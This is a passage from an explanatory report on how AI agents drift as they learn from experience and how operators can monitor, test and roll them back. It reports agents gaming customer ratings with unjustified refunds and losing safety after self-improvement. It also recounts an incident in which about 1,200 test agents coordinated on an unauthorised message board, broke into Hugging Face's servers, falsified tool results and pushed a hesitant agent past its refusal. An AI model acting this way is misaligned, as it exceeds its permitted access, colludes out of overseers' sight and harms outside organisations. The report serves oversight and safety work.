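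loss on the new tasks + λ × a penalty for changing what the old tasks need

The number λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. A larger λ protects old abilities better but makes new ones harder to learn. For weights, the penalty is half the sum of Fᵢ × (Rᵢ − Rᵢ,old)² over all the weights, where Fᵢ estimates how important weight i is to the old tasks. In the two-weight example, F would be large for the first weight and close to zero for the second, so most of the learning would happen in the second.

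Text needs other forms of protection. The memory system keeps notes that have repeatedly proved useful. The skill library merges similar skills before it discards any, and the model that rewrites the workflow receives a description of what the original version did well. The table compares how agents with and without this protection score on earlier tasks after learning new ones.

| What the agent changed | Earlier tasks | Ordinary learning (%) | With protection (%) |
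|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (average of two models) | Three mathematics topics | 81.6 | 83.3 |
| Skills (GPT-5 nano) | Algebra | 84.3 | 85.9 |
| Workflow (GPT-5.1) | Simple customer-service requests | 41.8 | 52.8 |
| Weights (Llama 3.2 3B) | Anatomy questions | 68.9 | 70.3 |

Both agents in each row have gone through the new learning, so a gap between them shows that protection helped but doesn't by itself show that the unprotected agent declined. For skills and weights, Yu and colleagues also tracked scores during the learning and report that scores on the earlier subjects fell continually. Most of the gaps are small, and the largest, for workflows, is eight of 68 tasks in a single round of testing.

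The losses had different causes. The workflow agent kept adding checks after failures on complex requests. Each check made sense for the case that prompted it, but together they led the agent to reject valid actions in simple cases. The skill library held up to 30 skills and discarded the least-used ones when it was full. While the agent was working on number theory, it rarely used its geometry skills, so the library discarded them. A refund agent with such a library could lose its skills for handling Christmas gifts over the summer, when it rarely needs them.

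### Notes that get worse with every rewrite

An agent's memory can get worse even when the tasks stay the same. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 puzzles that required working out a hidden rule from examples. After each puzzle, the model saw the correct solution and updated its notes, so wrong answers could not have caused errors in the notes.

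In one experiment, a model was tested on 19 puzzles that it solved every time without notes. After ten rounds of updating its notes one puzzle at a time, it solved only about 53% of them. When it wrote its notes from all 19 puzzles at once, it still solved every puzzle, even after 50 rounds. Both sets of notes came from the same solutions, so the decline must have come from the way the model updated them.

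The researchers then ran the experiment ten times on a larger set of 33 puzzles. An epoch is one pass through the whole set.

| | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 58.5 | 5.4 |
| After 1 epoch | 55.1 | 4.9 |
| After 10 epochs | 38.5 | 5.3 |

The no-memory score has an advantage because the researchers picked the 33 puzzles for being solvable without memory. But that advantage can't explain the fall from 55.1% to 38.5% between the first and tenth epochs, since both scores come from agents with notes.

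In other tests, the agents improved before they declined. On a simulated shopping website, notes from eight examples raised the success rate from 20% to 64%, but with notes from 128 examples the rate was back at 20%. Zhang and colleagues also let four recent models manage their own memory over 400 steps of puzzles. The models could inspect, revise and delete anything in it.

| Model | No memory (%) | Peak (%) | Step 400 (%) |
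|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

Claude Sonnet 5 still finished eight points higher than it would have without memory, so the decline did not cancel its gains. Some drop from a peak is also expected, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually partly luck, and each puzzle on a 50-puzzle test is worth two points. Falls of 22 points are harder to explain by luck.

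Repeated rewriting could spoil a refund agent's notes by making them too general. The agent might accurately note that a courier marked a parcel "delivered" when it was at the depot. The next update shortens this to "this courier's delivery records are sometimes wrong". A later one merges it with a note about another courier to give "delivery records are unreliable, so pay claims for missing parcels". An agent following that note would pay dishonest claims, and nothing left in it would help the agent notice the mistake.

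Zhang and colleagues saw GPT-5.4 merge lessons from puzzles with different rules and drop the conditions under which a lesson applied. When the puzzles were all of one kind, it instead wrote notes so specific that they failed on simple variations. To find out which part of the process did the most harm, they restricted what the model could do at each update.

| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy at step 400 (%) |
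|---|---|
| Rewrite existing notes | 43.2 |
| Only add notes, with the old ones in view | 50.0 |
| Add and delete notes, but not edit them | 64.0 |
| Only add notes, with the old ones hidden | 70.0 |
| Keep the original records and write no notes | 76.6 |

Showing the model its old notes while it writes new ones seems to do at least as much damage as rewriting, which Zhang and colleagues call the most damaging single step. Banning rewriting gained seven points, and hiding the old notes as well gained another 20. Errors in old notes apparently shape the new ones even when the old text stays untouched. Being able to delete notes also helped, but even the best notes did worse than the original records.

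Experience was valuable in these experiments as long as the agent kept it intact. On the household tasks in ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 mini succeeded 54% of the time without memory and 90% with complete records of earlier tasks in its prompt. With notes from summarising systems instead, it succeeded between 58% and 85% of the time, depending on the system. An agent that works for years can't rely on complete records alone, because they grow without limit and eventually have to be shortened or searched.

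Auto-Dreamer improved even though it repeatedly replaced its notes. When it rewrites them, it goes back to the original sessions, so it can recover details that the previous notes left out. It also waits until it has several sessions to compare. On ScienceWorld, rewriting after every ten sessions worked better than rewriting after every session or after every twenty.

### Better at the job and less careful

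An agent can improve on the measure its developer tracks while getting worse on another that nobody checks. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents that had learned to program better still refused requests for harmful code.

One agent, built on the large open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-480B, spent three rounds fixing real software bugs and saved the strategies it learned. A second, built on Qwen2.5-72B, revised its own workflow over 20 rounds to score higher on programming exercises. The researchers tested both agents on the same set of harmful requests before and after they learned. They also tried a simple remedy, telling the first agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions, and the second to consider safety when it combined answers.

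| | Before learning (%) | After learning (%) | With the remedy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: requests refused | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| Memory: harmful requests fulfilled | 0.6 | 20.6 | 13.1 |
| Workflow: requests refused | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |
| Workflow: harmful requests fulfilled | 54.4 | 83.1 | 77.5 |

The refusal rate alone exaggerates the change in the first agent. Its refusal rate fell by 45 percentage points, but the share of requests it fulfilled rose by only 20, so many of its attempts didn't produce working harmful code. The second agent's new workflow looked harmless. It generated three answers and combined them by picking out the best. That is sensible for ordinary programming, but the most detailed and complete answer to a harmful request was often the most dangerous.

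Changing a model's weights had a similar effect. Shao and colleagues tested several models that had trained on self-generated tasks, and all became less safe, although the tasks contained nothing openly harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before it trained on those tasks.

Agents can also learn to pursue a proxy, a measure that usually goes along with success but isn't the real goal. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent that remembered how customers had rated it, and gave it ten test requests every ten rounds. It behaved safely until round 60, when its results collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had given a customer an unjustified refund and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings. A shop that checked its agent in round 50 would have found nothing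 wrong, because a single later refund caused the change.

In a larger test, the researchers wrote the agents' memories themselves, making up 40 histories in sales, customer service, medicine and finance in which a shortcut had worked well. They then gave the agent a case where the shortcut was wrong. In one case, a medical agent told a patient with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply, because reassurance had earned good feedback before. The seven models acted against the interests of the user or the company in 71.8% of cases on average, and never did so without the memories. An instruction to treat the memories only as references lowered this to 51.4%. The histories were designed to mislead, so these figures show how easily a bad history can misdirect an agent, but give little indication of how often real work produces one.

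### Long runs with fixed weights

An agent whose weights and stored notes never change can still drift during a single long task. Every message and tool result goes into its prompt, so by the hundredth step the original instructions are a small part of what the model reads. When the prompt gets too long, the agent's program usually replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction.

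Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026) point out in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* that information can disappear at such steps while every component reports success, and they cite several recent papers on constraints that agents lose in this way. For example, a shop employee might tell the refund agent early in a long dispute not to pay until the courier has replied. If the summary keeps the customer's name, the order and the amount but leaves out this condition, the agent pays and no part of the system registers an error. The fault in Claude Code that deleted the model's earlier reasoning had a similar effect.

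Length may matter less than content. To test whether length alone explained the decline in their puzzle experiment, Zhang and colleagues padded the prompts to about 790,000 tokens, and accuracy changed by less than four points. But the puzzles were short and the question was always in view, so the result may not hold for a task whose crucial instruction appeared 200 messages earlier.

Drift within a run does not have to keep growing. Suppose an agent's behaviour moves two points further from its instructions at every step, but rereading those instructions corrects a fifth of the distance it has already moved. If d is the distance after one step, the distance after the next is:

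0.8 × d + 2

Starting from zero, the distance grows to 2, then 3.6, then 4.9, and levels off at 10, where each step's correction cancels its error. If a summary drops the instructions, the correction disappears and the distance grows by two points at every step, reaching 200 after a hundred steps. Hafez and colleagues cite work by Dongre and colleagues (2025) on "context equilibria", steady levels at which drift might settle like this.

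Zhang and colleagues' puzzle results show some levelling off in an agent that was updating its notes. After the first epoch, the agent could still solve 22 of the 33 puzzles at least once in ten runs, and nine epochs later it could solve 20, even though its average accuracy kept falling. Unlike damage to weights or notes, drift that exists only in the prompt is easy to fix, because starting a new session with the original instructions removes it.

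The most dramatic figures on long-running agents come from *Agent Drift* (January 2026), which reports that task success falls from 87.3% to 50.6% and that drift becomes detectable after a median of 73 interactions. These are projections from 847 simulated workflows, not measurements of deployed agents. Some of the comparison between stable and drifting workflows is also circular. The paper sorts them using an index that includes how often people have to intervene, then reports more human intervention in the drifting workflows as a consequence of drift.

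The simulation also projects that regularly summarising an agent's history would cut drift by about half. Zhang and colleagues tested repeated summarising on real models and found that it often made them worse. Operators should therefore treat the figures in *Agent Drift* as hypotheses to test, not as the rate at which an agent will decline.

### When experience helps

Agents improve most when something other than the agent checks whether it succeeded. LifeSkill drew its lessons from tasks that a program could mark. Training the lesson-writing model on another language model's judgments instead lowered accuracy on the database tasks from 82% to 70%. The simulated service agent learned only from customer ratings, and it began giving money away.

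The mix of cases also affects the quality of the notes. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on household tasks, notes were better when the model summarised one type of task at a time than when it summarised several together. In the puzzle experiments, though, seeing only one type made the notes too narrow. The shop could let its agent see every type of claim but keep separate notes on each. It should also keep the closed cases themselves, so that a later rewrite can start from the facts rather than an earlier summary.

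Finally, gains on new work don't show that an agent has improved overall if nobody measures what it may be losing. Most of the experiments with large gains reported task success but not safety, and Shao and colleagues' results suggest that safety can decline as task success rises.

None of these experiments followed an agent through months of real work. To find out whether experience helps in the long run, researchers would need to compare a learning agent with an identical copy that is reset to its original state before every case. The *Continual Learning Exam* describes such a comparison, with the same model, tasks, feedback and computing budget for both agents, but reports no results from one.

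For refunds, the experiment might work like this:

1. Both agents handle the same stream of several thousand simulated claims, with the same feedback and the same number of attempts at each. The simulation includes changes in policy, new couriers and some dishonest customers.
2. At regular intervals, the researchers copy both agents and test the copies, so that the tests themselves teach the agents nothing. They use current claims, older types of claim that still occur, and requests the agent ought to refuse.
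3. They repeat the whole experiment many times with the claims in a different order.
4. A third agent keeps its original records without summarising them, which would show whether any decline comes from the experience or from the rewriting.

Comparing the learning agent with the reset agent can separate changes in the agent from changes in the work. If both get worse in the same month, the claims have probably become harder. If only the learning agent gets worse, its experience is the likely cause. Measuring only at the end could miss that an agent improved for two months and then declined, as several of Zhang and colleagues' agents did over shorter periods.

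The repetitions are the expensive part, but more claims in one long stream can't replace them. The service agent collapsed at round 60 because of one refund, and it might have learned something harmless if the claims had come in a different order. Each complete history therefore counts as one observation, however many claims it contains. If final success rates varied between histories with a standard deviation of three points, detecting a difference of two points would take 36 histories per agent, according to the formula that Bjarnason and colleagues use for benchmark runs.

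## Can drift and emergent behaviour be detected and managed?

Comparing learning agents with reset ones requires dozens of complete histories, but a shop with one refund agent has only one. The shop has a good chance of noticing a steady decline if somebody checks enough claims. Rare failures, and behaviour that appears only when many agents work side by side, are much harder to catch in time.

Monitoring starts with a record of how the agent behaves when it is working well. The operator then chooses signals to watch, repeats a fixed set of test tasks, checks whether any change is larger than chance alone would produce, looks for the cause and responds.

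### A baseline and a fixed set of tasks

A baseline is a record of the agent's normal behaviour over enough runs to show its ordinary variation. Before release, the shop might run 200 saved claims five times each and record the success rate on each claim, the tools the agent called, the cost, and the share of claims it passed to a person. The shop would also save the versions of the model, instructions, tools and notes that produced those results. The first few weeks of live work would then add figures that tests can't provide, such as the usual number of complaints.

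The shop then repeats the same 200 claims every week, with the same saved order records and correct answers. Like the spring claims described earlier, these tests can't detect a change in the return policy, so a lasting fall in the score must come from the agent or something it depends on, such as the provider's servers. Comparing the score with results on live claims helps to show whether the agent or its work has changed.

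| | Live claims steady | Live claims worse |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed tasks steady** | No sign of a change | The work has probably changed, for example through a new policy or more gift claims |
| **Fixed tasks worse** | The agent has probably changed in a way that current claims rarely expose, or the live checks are missing errors | The agent has probably changed, and the work may have changed too |

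Comparing the results claim by claim makes the test more sensitive. Suppose the agent handles 180 of the 200 claims correctly in one week and 162 ten weeks later, with 24 claims going from right to wrong and six from wrong to right. If the changes were due only to chance, each would be equally likely to go in either direction, and at least 24 of the 30 would be for the worse in only about one in 1,400 comparisons.

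As in the proposed experiment with learning and reset agents, the shop should test only a copy of a learning agent, so that the original learns nothing from the test claims. The shop also needs a second set made up of recent claims, because the fixed set gradually stops resembling its current work.

### What each signal can miss

The share of correct outcomes is the best signal, but someone has to establish which outcomes were correct, and other signals are available sooner. If the agent stops checking courier records, its tool sequences may become less similar to those in the baseline within a day. If it starts repeating steps, the cost per claim rises. Complaints reveal wrongful refusals but seldom overpayments, because few customers complain about receiving too much money. A change in any of these signals is a reason to investigate, though the cause is sometimes an improvement.

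Hafez and colleagues compare the main approaches to monitoring and list what each may miss.

| What the operator watches | What may escape notice |
|---|---|
| Quality of the agent's answers | An earlier fault, while the answers still look plausible |
| Scores on benchmark tasks | Drift outside those tasks, or before the scores move |
| Logs of each component | Problems in the connections between components |
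| Violations of written rules | Harmful behaviour that nobody wrote a rule against |
| Departures from recorded normal behaviour | Drift in situations the record doesn't cover |

They propose another signal, which requires no correct answers. It measures how much an agent's reply influences the next message it receives:

1 − H(S′ | S, A) ÷ H(S′ | S)

S is the message the agent received, A is its reply, and S′ is the next message. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If S leaves 2 bits of uncertainty about the next message, and also knowing A reduces this to 1.5, the result is 0.25. A lasting fall in this value could mean that information is being lost between steps.

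When Hafez and colleagues replaced replies with others from the same conversation, the measure typically fell by 87% to 92%, so it responds to broken connections. But it could distinguish the model's influence from chance in only 25 of 58 conversations between a person and a model, and all 58 came from one person. They haven't tested an alarm threshold or measured a false-alarm rate or detection delay, so operators can't yet rely on it as an alarm.

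### Adding up the evidence, task by task

Several slightly bad weekly scores in a row are stronger evidence of drift than one. The cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial inspection, therefore keeps a running total of deviations from the expected score rather than checking each week separately.

Suppose the shop wants to know if the agent's success rate falls from 90% to 80%. Failures would become twice as common, and successes slightly less common. The test gives each result a score equal to the natural logarithm of that ratio:

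failure: ln(0.20 ÷ 0.10) = +0.693

success: ln(0.80 ÷ 0.90) = −0.118

The total starts at zero and can't go below it:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + score of the latest task)

Without this floor, a long good period would build up a large negative total, which a later decline would have to cancel before it could trigger an alarm.

While the agent succeeds 90% of the time, the average step is 0.1 × 0.693 − 0.9 × 0.118, or about −0.037, so the total keeps returning to zero. At 80%, the average step is 0.2 × 0.693 − 0.8 × 0.118, or about +0.044, so the total climbs. If the shop sets the alarm at 6, the alarm goes off on average about 135 tasks after the success rate falls (6 divided by the average step). A sudden breakdown triggers it much sooner, because nine failures in a row are enough.

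The total can also reach 6 by chance when the agent hasn't changed. The average time to such a false alarm is at least e⁶, or about 400 tasks, and a closer approximation for this example gives more than 10,000. A higher threshold makes false alarms much rarer but lengthens the delay in detecting a real change.

| Alarm threshold | Average delay after a fall to 80% | Guaranteed minimum for the average time to a false alarm |
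|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90 tasks | 55 tasks |
| 6 | 135 tasks | 403 tasks |
| 8 | 180 tasks | 2,981 tasks |

The test also separates Agents A and B, whose records were identical after a month. For A, which stayed at 90%, the scores for each fortnight's 100 cases add up to a negative total. For B, which lost two points a fortnight, the totals are negative for three fortnights and then +2.0, +2.0 and +5.3, so the alarm sounds by the sixth fortnight.

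The shop has to choose in advance what size of fall the test should detect, and smaller falls may go unnoticed for a long time. For example, at a success rate of 87%, the average step is still slightly negative. The calculation also assumes that results are independent, so 20 failures with a single cause, such as one courier's bad day, could set off the alarm.

### When nobody knows what change to expect

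Adaptive-window methods don't require a known success rate or a chosen size of fall. Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published a well-known one, ADWIN, in 2007. It keeps a list of recent results, which grows for as long as they look alike. After each new result, it tries different ways of cutting the list into an older and a newer part. It reports a change and discards old results if the success rates of the two parts differ by more than:

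√((1 ÷ n₀ + 1 ÷ n₁) × ln(4n ÷ δ) ÷ 2)

Here n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of results in the two parts, and n is their total. The shop chooses δ, the highest acceptable chance of a false alarm at each check.

This flexibility makes the method slower. With 1,000 older results at 90% and δ at 5%, it needs about 1,600 new results to detect a fall to 80%. A refined formula that uses the observed variability needs about 700, compared with 135 for the cumulative-sum test designed for exactly this fall. Detecting a fall to 50% takes fewer than 40 results, even with the simpler formula.

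ADWIN therefore suits large changes that nobody foresaw, including improvements, while the cumulative-sum test suits a specific decline that the operator worries about. An operator could run both. They should also keep the original baseline, because once ADWIN has discarded the older results, it compares new results only with the 80% success rate.

### When the right answer comes late or never

These delays are measured in checked tasks, and a busy agent handles many more tasks than people can check. Suppose the shop receives 50 claims a day and an employee investigates a random five of them. At that rate, 135 checks take 27 days. If each investigation also has to wait two weeks for a courier's reply, the alarm comes after about 41 days. By then the agent has decided about 2,050 claims and made about 205 more mistakes than it would have at 90% accuracy. Checking more claims each day would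 shorten the 27 days but not the two weeks.

Delayed feedback can also create a false trend. If customers usually take ten days to appeal against a refusal, last week's decisions will look better than last month's because most of the appeals haven't arrived yet. The shop should compare claims of the same age, for example by recording the results of each week's decisions 30 days later.

The shop may never learn of some wrongful refusals, because the customers may give up. Appeals and complaints alone therefore give a biased picture, which random checks correct. The shop can check risky claims more often if it weights the results. If it investigates every refund claim above $80 and one in 20 of the others, each mistake it finds among those others counts as 20. A language model could mark the remaining claims, but people would need to check a sample of its marks regularly, since the marking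 may drift too.

### Finding the cause

An alarm doesn't identify what has changed. If the shop has saved its old versions, it can restore them one at a time and repeat the fixed tasks. If success returns to 90% when the agent uses March's notes and everything else is current, the newer notes are the likely cause, perhaps because repeated rewriting has made them faulty. If the notes make no difference, the shop can try the old instructions, then the old model if the provider still offers it. Sometimes either of two changes is enough to cause the fault, so the shop has to reverse both to see an improvement.

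Some causes of drift produce no error message. InfoQ's *AI in Production* (2026), a report on a webinar for software engineers, mentions drift in embeddings, the lists of numbers that programs use to search text by meaning. If the shop changed the software that produces its embeddings, its agent might start retrieving the wrong notes.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR would also like developers to retrain models without certain data, to test whether that data caused the behaviour under investigation.

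### Releasing a change to a few customers

Correcting the agent changes it again, which can introduce new faults. The shop should therefore number every version of the instructions and memory, and record who made each change and why. It can then release the new version to a small, randomly chosen group of customers while the old version serves everyone else. Both versions operate under the same policies, with the same couriers and in the same season, so changes in the work can't explain a difference in their results.

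For example, suppose the shop sends 100 of a month's 1,000 claims to a new version that succeeds 80% of the time, while the old version succeeds 90%. The trial causes about ten extra mistakes, compared with 100 if the new version had handled all 1,000 claims. The 10-point gap is about 2.4 times the standard error, so the shop would probably notice it. The shop would probably miss a 2-point gap in a trial this small.

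In an even safer trial, the new version drafts decisions that nobody carries out. The shop can check refund amounts this way, but it can't learn how customers would have answered the new version's questions.

If the new version does worse, the shop rolls back to the previous one. It should decide beforehand what result will trigger a rollback, so that the people who built the new version don't have to judge it under pressure.

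### What rollback can't undo

Restoring last week's version of the agent or deleting a bad note doesn't undo what the agent has already done. The shop may be able to recover a wrong payment, but it can't take back somebody's address once another customer has read it. Ding and colleagues treat outside commitments, such as a partly completed purchase, as separate from an agent's memory, but want each one to remain traceable to the stored record that authorised it.

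Rollback can also restore things that people deliberately removed. If a customer asks the shop to delete an address in April, restoring March's memory in May brings the address back. The same may happen with a permission an employee has withdrawn. The shop therefore has to keep a separate list of deletions and withdrawals and apply them again after every rollback.

### Limits, review and a person in charge

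Limits on spending and permissions restrict the damage an agent can do before anyone detects a problem. With the $100 cap on each refund, 205 extra overpayments would cost at most $20,500. The shop might also set a combined daily limit for all its agents. Otherwise two agents could each pay $100 on the same claim without exceeding the cap.

People should review alarms and the riskiest decisions. Reviewers may stop reading carefully after approving hundreds of correct refunds, so the shop can occasionally insert a claim with a known error and see whether they catch it.

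One named person also needs the authority to stop the agent and the duty to act on an alarm. British financial firms can't pass this duty to a supplier's software. In November 2026, their regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reminded firms that use agents that regulatory obligations stay with the business and its senior managers (Professional Adviser, *FCA warning on agentic AI*, 2026). The FCA also wants agents to have clear limits that protect consumers (O'Hanlon, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, 2026). Mannix (2026) argues in *Why AI agents are like staff you can't trust* that risk managers need to take a more adversarial approach because these systems are uncertain.

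### Why tests of single agents miss group behaviour

When agents share files, messages or accounts, one agent's output can enter another's prompt. Testing an agent alone doesn't show how it responds to other agents' output. The number of possible combinations also grows quickly with the number of agents. Among 1,200 agents there are 719,400 pairs, before counting larger groups.

A rare action by one agent can also become common in a group. Suppose an agent has a one-in-1,000 chance per run of finding a forbidden shortcut and leaving a note about it where other agents can read it. A tester who runs that agent alone 300 times has a 74% chance of never seeing this happen. If 1,200 such agents work at once, there is a 70% chance that at least one leaves the note, and many of the others may then follow it.

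A limited release may miss this too, because some behaviour may appear only when a thousand agents run together, not a handful. Testers need groups of realistic size that share the same systems as in real use. They can also send agents fake messages from a supposed colleague, such as one telling the refund agent to skip the identity check, and count how many agents obey.

### 1,200 agents on a message board

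In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in a test of their ability to exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but many began to communicate, and some broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. They published their findings in August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

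The message records and about 1,300 transcripts show much of what happened. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to form a group, yet they divided up the work and developed rules for pausing or vetoing one another's plans. One agent issued hundreds of assignments. Some agents ruined their own chances on the test to gather information for the others.

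Many of the agents had tasks that they couldn't solve in the permitted way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Messages from other agents clearly influenced what some agents did. One agent paused because running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead. A test without that message might have recorded a refusal. A few agents did decline to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset.

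The agents' motives are less certain. METR's team used AI to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It tagged 97 as wanting access to the program that scored the test, or information about it, and 89 as looking for solutions or other agents' records. The main motive seemed to be understanding or obtaining the scoring program for about 60%, and finding solutions or records for about 30%. Many agents wrongly believed that the program would reject an answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version didn't check for this, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

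METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced them, was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators couldn't run the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it. If they could run it, they might truthfully tell some agents that the scoring program doesn't check how they got an answer. If far fewer of those agents then looked for ways to deceive the program, that would support METR's explanation.

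### Warnings that nobody connected

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before the attack. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the alert did not stop the testing. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, OpenAI paused some tests, repaired the affected system and started again. The people leading that response did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

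OpenAI had detected part of the problem, but the information did not reach the people who could act on it. The company has since written clearer rules on when staff must report a concern, who has to respond, and who can stop a run or approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but they were not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate probably overstates how well the monitors work, because OpenAI used hindsight from the incident to improve them. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, so its report can't confirm the estimate.

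Operators also need records that agents can't alter. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool results that agents had deliberately falsified, though METR found only small, obvious tests of the technique. Operators can't count on agents to report each other. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did. Some saw no way to do it, so operators could give agents a simple way to report a problem and to stop when a task appears impossible. OpenAI now trains its models to recognise broken tasks and stop safely.

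### Is monitoring enough?

Those who rely on monitoring point out that nobody can predict every failure and that strict limits also prevent useful work. They would let capable agents act, watch them closely and intervene when necessary. Others want to limit what agents can do before they start, by withholding tools and permissions or by slowing the development of more capable models.

Monitoring can prevent serious harm only if:

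time to detect + time to stop < time until the harm becomes irreversible

If an agent's refund decisions get worse slowly, there is plenty of time to notice and correct the problem, especially if each payment is capped. At Hugging Face, hundreds of agents joined the attack within hours of the first successful intrusion, so even a weekly review would have been too late. An automatic monitor that could stop the agents might have been fast enough.

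In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

OpenAI has combined the two approaches. It expanded its monitoring and paused some training, and in August it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while gathering more evidence of safety. It accepts that it may have to slow capability development so that safeguards stay ahead of the risks. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay on Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. If she is right, developers can't count on learning from a series of small accidents.

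A limit adopted by one company doesn't stop others from continuing. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to reach similar capabilities soon. A delay may still give the company that adopts the limit time to build and test better monitors for its own models.

Better evidence on detection could settle much of this disagreement. To gather it, independent testers would plant many kinds of harmful behaviour, including attempts to avoid detection and kinds the monitor's builders had never seen, in large groups of agents. They would measure how often the monitor raised the alarm, how often the alarm was false, and whether people or automatic controls stopped the agents before any irreversible step. They would repeat the test with each new generation of models.

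If the controls stopped all of 3,000 independent attempts in time, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. In 10,000 real attempts, up to about ten might still succeed. A shop could accept ten bad refunds of $100, but a company whose agents could break into other organisations' servers could not accept ten break-ins, so it would need much stronger evidence or stricter limits beforehand. If these controls worked less often as models became more capable, the case for limiting capabilities first would become much stronger.
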